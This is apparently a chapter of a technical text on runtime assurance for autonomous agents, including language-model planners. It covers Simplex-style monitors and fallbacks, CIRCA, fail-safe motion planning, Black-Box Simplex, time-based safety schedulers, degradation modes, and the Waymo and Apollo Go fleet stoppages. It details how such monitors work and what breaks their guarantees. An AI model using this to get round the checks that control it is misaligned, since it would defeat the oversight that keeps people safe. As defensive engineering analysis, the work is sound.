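### When the monitor is too cautious

A monitor can keep a vehicle safe by never letting the agent drive, but this makes the agent useless, and some systems come close to it. In Musau and colleagues' simulations, the learned controller drove the car 80% of the time when the monitor assumed that its model of the car was exact. That share fell to 38% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45% in the model's parameters, and to 1.6% when the car also had to estimate its own position.

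Jäger and colleagues' robot shows that an agent may add little to its fallback. On a track with square corners, the robot averaged 0.492 m/s with the agent and the fallback together and 0.490 m/s with the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path with the agent. On a gently curving track, however, the agent raised the speed from 0.498 to 0.543 m/s. One reason for the poor result is the 12.45-second wait, the longest the fallback needed to settle in the simulations.

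One way to make the monitor less restrictive is to provide more than one fallback. A vehicle at 15 m/s that is 25 metres from an obstacle can't stop in time, but it may be able to steer into an empty lane. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the safe sets of several fallbacks and uses properties calculated in advance to keep the online check fast. Its agent needed only one brief intervention per run on average, while the vehicle stayed within 1 metre of its path.

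Another option is to let the agent try again. In Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the monitor sends the agent the safety constraint its command broke and requests a new command. If that also fails, the fallback takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always meets the constraints, but they don't limit how long the second attempt can take. If the vehicle's model has already used its 1.5 seconds, the fallback must start braking without waiting for another answer.

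Retraining also reduces interventions, and it doesn't weaken the safety argument, which doesn't depend on any assumptions about the agent. So far the evidence comes from small networks with accurate simulators. A large language model is much harder to retrain on a vehicle, and retraining it won't help if the fallback takes over because the hardware is slow.

None of these methods removes the caution that real uncertainty requires. If the road may be icy, the monitor has to allow for ice. Better measurements of the road would let the agent drive more often, but relaxing the monitor's rule without them would break the guarantee.

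### When the fallback can't see the danger

The other objection is that a fallback that brakes only for obstacles a neural network has recognised will fail to brake for a pedestrian the network misses. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about formal reasoning, which can be correct about a model of the world that omits the pedestrian.

One reply is to give the fallback a simpler question. It doesn't need to know what an object is, only that something solid is in the way. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier system, Perception Simplex, which answers this with lidar and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies:

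y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the fallback is sure to detect a 0.5-metre-high obstacle at 30 metres, but a 0.3-metre one only at 10 metres. With the same brakes and delays as before, the vehicle can travel at 15 m/s if it only has to stop for the taller obstacle. To stop for the shorter one as well, it must stay below about 7.8 m/s.

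A check like this might have helped in Tempe. The software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and full braking needed 1.1 seconds. A fallback that ignored how the software classified her would have had 0.4 seconds for all its other delays.

A fallback that only detects whether an object exists will also brake for objects beside the road. Bansal and colleagues let the fallback use the agent's learned lane detector to ignore those objects, although safety standards normally forbid a safety system to rely on unverified learned components. They argue that some uses are acceptable, and choose lane detection because neither it nor the agent's obstacle detector depends on the other. But both may use the same camera. If low sun washes out the image, the obstacle detector could miss a pedestrian while the lane detector wrongly places her outside the lane. The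 fallback would then ignore her even though the lidar detected her.

In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the fallback both used distances from the same lidar, so a false reading could cause errors in both.

Distance sensors also miss dangers that aren't physical obstacles. A sensor can stop a hospital robot from hitting a patient, but it can't detect that the robot is handing over the wrong medicine. If only the agent's own learned perception can recognise such a mistake, nothing independent of the agent can trigger the fallback.

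## Replacing one plan with another without a gap in safety

A vehicle can stay safe by braking to a stop. To keep moving safely, it needs a new plan before the old one stops being safe to follow, and the switch between them must be safe too. Since the early 1990s, researchers have approached this by making sure the machine always has something safe to do while it waits for a new plan, so the planner can take as long as it needs.

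### CIRCA

Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, describe CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture. Their example is a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. No part may fall off the end of the belt, and when an emergency light comes on, the arm has 30 seconds to push a button. Parts with unfamiliar shapes sometimes arrive, and nobody can predict how long the planner will take to work out how to pack them.

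CIRCA divides the work among three programs:

- The planner builds a set of reactions. Each one pairs a test with an action, such as "if the gripper holds a rectangular part, place it in the box".
- The scheduler uses the WCET of each reaction to look for a repeating timetable in which every reaction runs often enough.
- The real-time part runs the current timetable over and over on its own processor, and does nothing else.

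When an unfamiliar part arrives, the real-time subsystem puts it on a table and notifies the planner. The subsystem keeps clearing the belt and checking the light until a new plan is ready, however long that takes. If the table fills up, the subsystem stops the belt.

A language model could replace the planner, because safety doesn't depend on when the planner finishes. But the model would have to produce reactions with known worst-case execution times so that the scheduler could check them.

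### How CIRCA derives its deadlines

The planner works from a model of the world that lists possible states and the changes between them. Some changes are events, such as the light coming on, which can happen at any moment. Others take at least a known amount of time, such as the 30 seconds between the light coming on and failure, and these minimum times set the deadlines.

In the worst case, the light comes on just after the robot has tested it. The robot then notices only at the next test, one full period later, and still has to carry out the reaction:

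period + WCET < minimum time to failure

If testing the light and pushing the button take 3.6 seconds, the robot must test the light at least every 26.4 seconds. If it is carrying a part, it must first halt and put the part down. If the three reactions take 7 seconds in total, their periods must add up to less than 23 seconds.

The planner has to divide that waiting time so that each reaction gets a workable period. Musliner and colleagues give the example of two reactions that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and must both finish within 500. Dividing the spare 390 milliseconds in proportion to their lengths would give the short reaction a period of 35 milliseconds, which is too short because the long reaction alone occupies the processor for 100. The planner therefore gives each period 100 milliseconds first and divides only the rest proportionally, which produces periods of 117 and 272 milliseconds.

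A plan is complete when no state the robot can reach leads to failure, and no event or passage of time can take the robot outside the states the plan covers. The robot can follow such a plan indefinitely. One version of the packing problem had over 5,100 possible states, but the planner examined only 330 because each action it chose ruled out many states. The finished plan allowed 158 states.

This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model omits a state that can occur, the plan may have no reaction for it.

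### Switching between plans

Switching between two complete plans isn't automatically safe. In *CIRCA*, the dissertation behind the project, Musliner (1993) requires the old and new plans to share at least one state, and allows the switch only in a shared state. For example, a mobile robot with one plan for a corridor and another for the room at the end of it can switch while standing still in the doorway if both plans cover that state. In the packing example, a new plan usually covers everything the old one did and adds a new shape, so the robot can switch at any time.

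The robot must also stay in the shared state until the switch is complete. Musliner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a program that demolishes a building after checking that nobody is inside. Someone could enter between the check and the explosion. A ring of sensors several metres from the building solves this, because a clear reading means nobody can reach the door in the next few seconds.

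Loading a new plan also takes time, so CIRCA schedules it like any other reaction. In most of Musliner's experiments, the real-time part read up to 500 characters of the new plan at a time, which took about 15 milliseconds. The switch itself only changed a few pointers in memory.

The prototype could not enforce its guarantees, because it ran on Unix, which can interrupt any program for an unpredictable time. One reaction normally took about 5 or 12 milliseconds, depending on whether it had to act, but sometimes took more than 15 while the computer was using its disk. Musliner concluded that a real-time operating system would solve this, but had not yet tried one.

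### When no timetable exists

If the scheduler can't fit all the reactions into a timetable, the planner goes back and tries other actions. Meanwhile, the robot continues with its old plan. If no combination works, CIRCA has to change the problem. Musliner tried or described several changes:

| Change | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the belt | More time for each part | Fewer parts packed |
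| Place parts faster but less precisely | Placing takes 2.5 seconds instead of 4 | Boxes are 59% full instead of 70% |
| Stop guaranteeing that parts stay on the belt | The robot can still guarantee a response to frequent alerts | Some parts may fall |
| Ignore the emergency light | Parts can arrive every 27 seconds instead of every 33 | The robot misses every alert |

CIRCA can work out the consequences of each change before adopting it, but it doesn't choose which change to make. Musliner left that problem for later work.

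Removing a guarantee can have surprising effects. When Musliner removed the guarantee for parts on the belt, the robot sometimes let many of them fall off even when they arrived slowly. It kept picking up the same part from the table and putting it back to answer an alert, while parts fell off the belt. The planner had treated parts on the table and on the belt as equally important. Giving priority to the belt stopped this cycle.

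### Driving plans that end in a stop

Traffic has too many possible states for a planner to list as CIRCA does. Fail-safe motion planning instead includes a safe stop in every plan. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff, 2016), the planner keeps an emergency manoeuvre available to stop the vehicle without a collision. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) develops the approach further. The vehicle follows an intended path only after the software has verified it as safe.

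*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the cycle clearly. Each plan has an intended part, which lasts until the next planning step, and a fail-safe part, which leads to a safe state:

1. The vehicle starts with a verified plan, A.
2. While it drives the intended part of A, the planner prepares plan B, which starts where that part ends.
3. The software checks all of B, including its stop, against the possible movements of other road users.
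4. If B passes, the vehicle switches to it. If B is late or fails the check, the vehicle continues along A, whose next part is the stop.

The vehicle in the worked example travels at 10 m/s and makes a new plan every 1.5 seconds. It covers 15 metres during the intended part, 5 during the fixed delays and 10 while braking, so it can accept a plan only if the next 30 metres will stay clear. That is exactly as far as it can see. If planning took 3 seconds, it would need 45 clear metres, so it would have to drive more slowly.

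The program that steers and brakes must have the whole plan, including the stop, before the vehicle starts to follow it. If the planner then crashes, the vehicle can still stop.

The designer can choose how hard the vehicle brakes in the fail-safe part. Braking at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 is more comfortable, but takes 20 metres instead of 10. The vehicle then needs 40 metres of clear road, so more plans fail the check and the vehicle has to stop more often.

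A plan must also end in a state where the agent can remain safe. In 2018, Pek and Althoff introduced "invariably safe sets", regions in which a vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, and a way to approximate them quickly enough for use while driving. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) similarly requires every plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can brake without a collision. Extending the current plan with that stop is then always a valid option.

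### How well fail-safe planning works

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The vehicle followed only safe paths, even when its main planner didn't know that other road users existed. This is strong evidence that the method's safety doesn't depend on the planner's quality. The tests were simulations, and Althoff reported no loss of driving performance in them, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the work (TUM, 2020).

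Their guarantee, called "legal safety", holds whatever other road users do, as long as they obey the traffic rules. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which applies the method to streets where parked cars or buildings hide other road users, makes a similar assumption. It also assumes that the vehicle starts with a safe plan and that the software never underestimates where others could go.

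The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre such as a stop may itself cause a collision when other road users break the rules, for example when a car is following too closely.

### Black-Box Simplex

Fail-safe planning relies on a planner that can produce suitable stops. The basic Simplex design relies on a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, require neither the agent nor the fallback to be correct. A trusted decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step:

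1. The agent proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds further commands that should lead to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the whole sequence is "permanently safe", meaning that the machine stays safe if it carries out every command and then repeats the last one forever.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes that command unless it is the only one left.

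The machine starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. After each command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe, so the machine never runs out of safe commands. If the agent, the fallback or the check takes too long, the module stops waiting and uses the stored sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The aircraft started on a large circle, flying towards the centre, and the agent sent each one straight towards the opposite side. The fallback used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system that researchers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. The first stored sequence had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

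The rule was that no two aircraft could come within 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) of each other. The closest distances were:

| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but Black-Box Simplex changed the agent's routes much less. With 15, the aircraft flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

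The simulations don't show that the checks would finish in time on real aircraft. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on a single processor, but the system chooses new commands every 2 seconds. If the checks finished late, the aircraft would stay safe but might keep circling.

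The F-16 checks also relied on an exact model of the aircraft. If wind or sensor errors matter, the module has to check every path they could cause. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about 2 milliseconds, but it is much harder for aircraft.

### Turning a safety certificate into time

Suppose a car needs 20 milliseconds to compute and check a new plan, but its current plan will be safe for only another 19. Malik uses this case to show what is wrong with a yes-or-no safety check. The current plan passes the check because it is still safe, but it is already too late to replace it in time. The scheduler needs a measure of how much safe time is left.

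A safety certificate shows that a plan is safe as long as some quantity, such as the spare distance to an obstacle, stays above a limit. Malik converts the spare distance h into time by using α(s), the fastest rate at which the distance could shrink when s metres are left:

remaining safe time = ∫₀ʰ ds/α(s)

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at a steady speed, α is constant, so the result is the spare distance divided by the speed. For one car following another, the closing speed can grow, and the integral gives the square-root formula used earlier to set the deadline. In both cases, the result must never exceed the true safe time or fall by more than one second per second.

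Let Δt be the time between checks and L the longest replanning latency. Malik's scheduler follows two rules:

- Start replanning when the remaining safe time falls to L + 2Δt.
- Switch to the fallback when it falls to Δt.

The second rule is needed because the scheduler can't react between checks. If Δt or less remains at one check, the time could run out before the next.

The first rule allows for one late detection. The remaining time might cross the threshold just after a check, so almost Δt could pass before the scheduler detects this. More than L + Δt would still remain, so a plan that arrives within L would arrive with more than Δt left, before the fallback takes over.

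Suppose the vehicle's replanning latency is at most 1.5 seconds and its scheduler checks every 0.05 seconds. It starts replanning at 1.6 seconds and falls back at 0.05. If a check finds 1.62 seconds left, the following happens:

| Time since the request | Safe time left | Action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 s | 1.62 s | Keep the current plan |
| 0 s | 1.57 s | Request a new plan |
| 1.50 s | 0.07 s | Latest time the new plan should arrive |
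| 1.55 s | 0.02 s | Fall back if it hasn't arrived |

This makes 10 m/s slightly too fast for the vehicle. When it first detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead, it has only 1.5 seconds of safe time, but guaranteeing a new plan takes 1.6 seconds. The vehicle would have to slow to about 9.7 m/s.

A new plan also needs enough safe time of its own. Malik's scheduler can accept a plan with only slightly more than Δt of safe time left, which is safe but may trigger the fallback almost immediately. To be sure of staying in control, the agent needs a plan with more than 1.6 seconds of safe time.

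### What a late plan costs

If the model takes 3 seconds instead of 1.5, the vehicle still falls back at the same moment. The scheduler doesn't need information about why the plan is missing or when it will arrive. Malik assumes L is finite, but the safety argument doesn't depend on its value, which only determines whether the new plan arrives before the fallback takes over.

A late plan therefore reduces availability, the share of time in which the agent can do its job, but not safety. A proven bound on the model's response time ensures that the agent keeps control. Without that bound, the vehicle can still be safe, but nobody can promise that it won't stop.

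This means a designer can choose L from measurements, even for a language model with no proven WCET. Suppose one plan in 100 takes longer than 1.5 seconds and one in 1,000 takes longer than 3. If the vehicle requests 600 plans an hour as it approaches obstacles, the choice is:

| L | Start replanning at | Highest speed | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1.6 s | 9.7 m/s | 6 an hour |
| 3 s | 3.1 s | 6.9 m/s | 0.6 an hour |

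If the measurements are too optimistic, the vehicle will stop more often than expected, but it will still stop in time. In Malik's algorithm the fallback is permanent, so a practical vehicle also needs a verified rule for returning control to the agent.

Most of the evidence for this conclusion comes from proofs. In Malik's simulations, no plan was late and the scheduler never needed the fallback. Mehmood and colleagues tested interruptions caused by rejected plans rather than late ones. In their simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the decision module rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and every robot still reached its target without a collision.

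### What can break the guarantee

Malik's proof depends on these conditions:

- The certificate never overestimates the remaining safe time.
- The fallback is safe in every state in which the vehicle might switch to it, and stays safe afterwards.
- The switch to the fallback is instantaneous.
- The scheduler makes every check on time.
- The old plan stays in force, unchanged, until the software has verified and accepted a new one.

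Switching to a fallback plan always takes time. Suppose a check runs when a vehicle has 0.051 seconds left to start braking. This is just above the threshold, so the vehicle continues. At the next check, only 0.001 seconds remain, which triggers the fallback, but the switch takes 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s, the vehicle starts braking about a metre too late and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

The designer can correct this by adding the longest switching time to both thresholds. If switching takes at most 0.1 seconds, the vehicle starts replanning at 1.7 seconds and falls back at 0.15 seconds. Alternatively, the certificate can include the delay. Malik does this for braking in the car-following example, where a reaction time of 0.18 seconds adds 0.72 metres to the safe gap.

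An incorrect certificate can do more damage. Suppose it assumes the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the vehicle can manage only 3 m/s². When the scheduler calculates that 0.05 seconds are left, the vehicle is 15.5 metres from the obstacle but needs 21.7 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, even though every program ran on time.

The condition on the fallback is the hardest to meet for an agent that invents its own plans. Suppose a language model plans to steer around an obstacle, and its next plan is late when the vehicle is halfway between lanes. A fallback that brakes in a straight line could leave the vehicle stopped across both lanes. Malik requires engineers to check every such state in advance, but they can't do this for plans the agent hasn't made yet.

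Fail-safe planning and Black-Box Simplex avoid this problem by checking that each new plan has a safe way out before the vehicle starts to follow it. This check can be slow, because a delay in approval only makes the new plan late. Only the parts that keep the vehicle safe in the meantime have hard deadlines, and they can be very simple. On a small microcontroller, Malik's calculation of the remaining safe time typically took 2 microseconds, compared with 121 microseconds for a method that simulated the cars' motion at every check.

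## Degrading in steps when stopping is not safe

In the worked example, the fallback always ends with the vehicle stationary in its lane, which can cause a crash on a fast road. A driver who approaches at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary vehicle until the driver is 50 metres away, the driver hits it at about 14 m/s.

In the car industry, a minimal risk condition is the stopped state that ends a trip early, and a minimal risk manoeuvre is how the car reaches it. Stopping in lane is the simplest such manoeuvre, but the designer should provide better options and keep it as the last resort.

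### A ladder of modes

A ladder for the vehicle might have four modes. The figures are illustrative:

| Mode | Enter when | Time limit | Return to a higher mode when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning, up to 9.7 m/s | All checks pass | None | Already the highest mode |
| Slow driving with a simpler planner, up to 5 m/s | Three of the model's last 20 plans were late | 10 minutes | The model answers 40 test requests in a row on time |
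| Pulling over | The 10 minutes run out, or a backup part has replaced a failed one | 2 minutes | The vehicle has parked and passes a self-test |
| Stopping in lane | The vehicle can't reach a stopping place | None that the vehicle can enforce | A route to a stopping place opens, or a person clears the vehicle to drive |

The verified fallback is available in every mode. If a single plan is late, the fallback brakes until a new plan passes the checks, and the mode doesn't change.

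Each mode has to last long enough for the vehicle to reach the next one. At 5 m/s, a vehicle that takes two minutes to pull over travels 600 metres. On a 2-kilometre elevated road with no hard shoulder, it might need 400 seconds to reach the exit, so its backup battery, steering and sensors must all last that long. If they can't, the vehicle shouldn't use that road. The slow mode needs a similar restriction, because a vehicle moving at 5 m/s among cars doing 20 m/s is also a hazard. In such traffic, the vehicle should leave at the first exit.

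The vehicle may move down several modes at once, since a steering failure leaves no time for slow driving, but it should move back up only one mode at a time.

### Preventing rapid switching

If the same threshold determines when the vehicle slows down and when it speeds up again, a model that hovers around that threshold will make the vehicle alternate between the two. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means making the condition for speeding up again stricter than the condition for slowing down.

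Suppose a healthy model is late once in 100 plans and an overloaded one is late once in ten. At one test request every 1.5 seconds, 40 requests take a minute. The chances of passing are:

healthy model: 0.99⁴⁰ = 67%

overloaded model: 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5%

A test of only ten requests would let the overloaded model return 35% of the time. The condition for entering a degraded mode needs the same care, because at 600 plans an hour, a healthy model would have two late plans in 20 about once an hour, but three less than once in ten hours.

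These figures assume that late answers are independent. If late answers cluster at difficult junctions, the model may pass its test on an easy stretch and fail again at the next junction. The designer can therefore have the vehicle double the length of the test each time it drops back soon after returning, and end the trip after the third such drop.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

Apollo 11's landing computer dropped work in a planned order while steering two astronauts towards the Moon. It started a new round of navigation and steering calculations every two seconds. On 20 July 1969, a radar that the landing didn't need sent the computer a stream of meaningless signals, and counting them used about 13% of its time. Some rounds were still running when the next began, and each one took up memory. When the memory ran out, the computer displayed an alarm, code 1202 or 1201, and restarted its software.

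The programmers had decided in advance which jobs would resume after a restart, and from what point. Navigation and engine control continued. The restart dropped the leftover rounds, along with some figures the crew had asked to see on their display.

The restarts cleared the backlog but did not remove its cause. In a later, busier phase of the descent, three alarms came within about 40 seconds. The alarms ended after Neil Armstrong switched to a partly manual mode that needed less computing, in effect a lower rung of the ladder.

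The flight controllers had prepared too. In a rehearsal about two weeks earlier, a similar alarm had led them to abort a landing that could have continued. Afterwards they wrote down the right response to each alarm code, so during the real landing they could tell the crew within seconds to go on.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to Waymo (2026), a filing to the state regulator. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer.

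This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the same events as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that stationary cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

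The city had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. Its dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

### Remote assistance is a queue

Suppose 40 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can handle 80 requests a minute. If the cars send 160 a minute, after ten minutes:

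requests waiting = (160 − 80) × 10 = 800

wait for a new request = 800 / 80 = 10 minutes

The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

This calculation assumes a very large fleet. In a fleet of 800, the queue would level off because waiting cars send no new requests. The assistants can serve each car only once every 800 / 80 = 10 minutes, so if each car drives for five minutes between requests, it then waits for five, and about 400 cars are stationary at any moment. If the cars needed help only every ten minutes, the same assistants could almost keep up.

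The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If five are in a line, helping the fourth does nothing until the first three have moved. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. This was speculation, written before Waymo had explained the backlog.

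Smith also considered a loss of wireless communication. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage affected cellular networks, but Waymo blames the volume of requests.

The vehicle's wait for confirmation had no time limit. Its designer should give every request for help a deadline, say 20 seconds, and a next step that the vehicle can carry out alone. The vehicle could cross the junction if its own checks show it is clear, and otherwise turn off or park before reaching it. Human advice then becomes optional work that improves the result if it arrives in time.

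This is risky because Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that crosses a dark junction after a wrong decision could kill someone. The step after the deadline must therefore pass the same safety checks as any other plan. The vehicle must also request confirmation while it can still reach a side street or a parking space.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, failed more suddenly in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors opened, but people hesitated to step out into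 heavy traffic.

Some of the cars had stopped on elevated roads. Police said nobody was injured, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of some cars being hit from behind.

Help was as unpredictable as in San Francisco. One passenger's screen displayed a five-minute wait for staff. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

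The cause is still uncertain. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure". Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop". A later commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. That would explain why so many stopped together, but it isn't an official finding. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

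A few weeks after the failure, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorities had resumed approvals by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, mostly in the suburbs.

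### When a whole fleet stops

A designer who assesses one car at a time can miss the danger of many cars stopping at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 spends 0.1% of its time stuck in a lane. If the cars fail independently, fewer than one is stuck on average, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If they all depend on the same network and it fails 0.1% of the time, the average is the same, but all 800 cars stop together. Even 100 stopped cars would overwhelm most recovery services. Ten crews that each need 30 minutes per car would take five hours to clear those 100.

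Stopping in lane may therefore be acceptable for one car on a quiet street but dangerous for a fleet there, because the blocked road also holds up ambulances and recovery crews. The designer has to look for every shared cause that could make many cars degrade at the same time, such as a power cut, a network failure, a software update or a map error. For each one, the cars need a way to leave the road that doesn't depend on the part that failed.

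The fleet also needs its own ladder. In the queue example, the operator could act when requests pass 64 a minute, or 80% of capacity:

1. Accept no new trips in the affected area, and route other cars around it.
2. Send empty cars to parking places in small groups.
3. Drop off the remaining passengers at the nearest safe place and park those cars too.

Waymo did much of this, but almost an hour after the surge began. One of its managers told the city hearing that it had not paused at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Fortune and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. An earlier pause would have left some riders to find another way home in a blackout, but it would also have stopped new trips from adding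 to the queue. In an earthquake, the blocked roads could do far more harm.

When the trouble ends, the cars should return in stages. If hundreds resume at the same moment, their requests can overload the assistants again.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has made changes to reduce requests for help and to improve how staff handle them. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars have an explanation for dark signals and request fewer confirmations. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the company has also given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency. Waymo declined to tell the city when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

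In the 800-car example, halving the requests would bring the load down to the most the assistants can handle. But such a fix works only for the cause it was built for. A flood or an earthquake could produce thousands of requests about blocked roads, and marking the area as a power cut would do little to reduce them.

### Rules on minimal-risk stops

California approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026, and they take effect in stages. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to describe how its vehicle comes to a controlled stop after a failure that endangers people. The description must cover how the vehicle moves a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where practicable, and the systems that keep it going until it reaches a place where it can stop. For driverless vehicles, the manufacturer must continuously monitor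 the communication link, use a redundant network, and explain what happens if the link fails or degrades.

The provision on stopping calls for a description but sets no limit on how long a vehicle may block a lane. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definitions should include a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Smith thinks that if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably should not count as level 4, the level at which a vehicle must reach safety without human help.

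Other parts of the rules do set time limits. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This limit covers calls from officials, so it wouldn't have shortened the cars' own wait for confirmation. Officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can restrict the size of a fleet when safety requires it.

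Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether several of their cars stopped together. The term covers only stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving or driving the car. That definition would have left out more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. The state's Public Utilities Commission uses a broader measure that includes any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

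A California bill, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to an April 2026 analysis from the California Legislature. A fleet of 800 cars would need at least 267 people, who could handle about 534 requests a minute at 30 seconds each. That would be more than enough for the surge in the example, but remote staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection.

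China's draft mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to rely on its own local controls when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to a July commentary by 凤凰网科技. The standard had not received final approval at the time of the commentary.

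## When the model is remote or calls tools

An agent whose model runs in another company's data centre can lose contact with it. Even when the connection works, several delays are outside the designer's control:

- **The network.** Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 2,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds. A weak mobile signal can add seconds.
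- **Queues.** The request may wait behind those of other customers.
- **Batching.** The server generates tokens for many customers in the same step, so other people's long prompts can slow the agent's answer.
- **Outages.** *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's services, names infrastructure as the main cause of incidents with language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 severe incidents and recommends switching automatically to working equipment.
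- **Tools.** A web search, database query or software test may have no time limit at all.

### Measured response times

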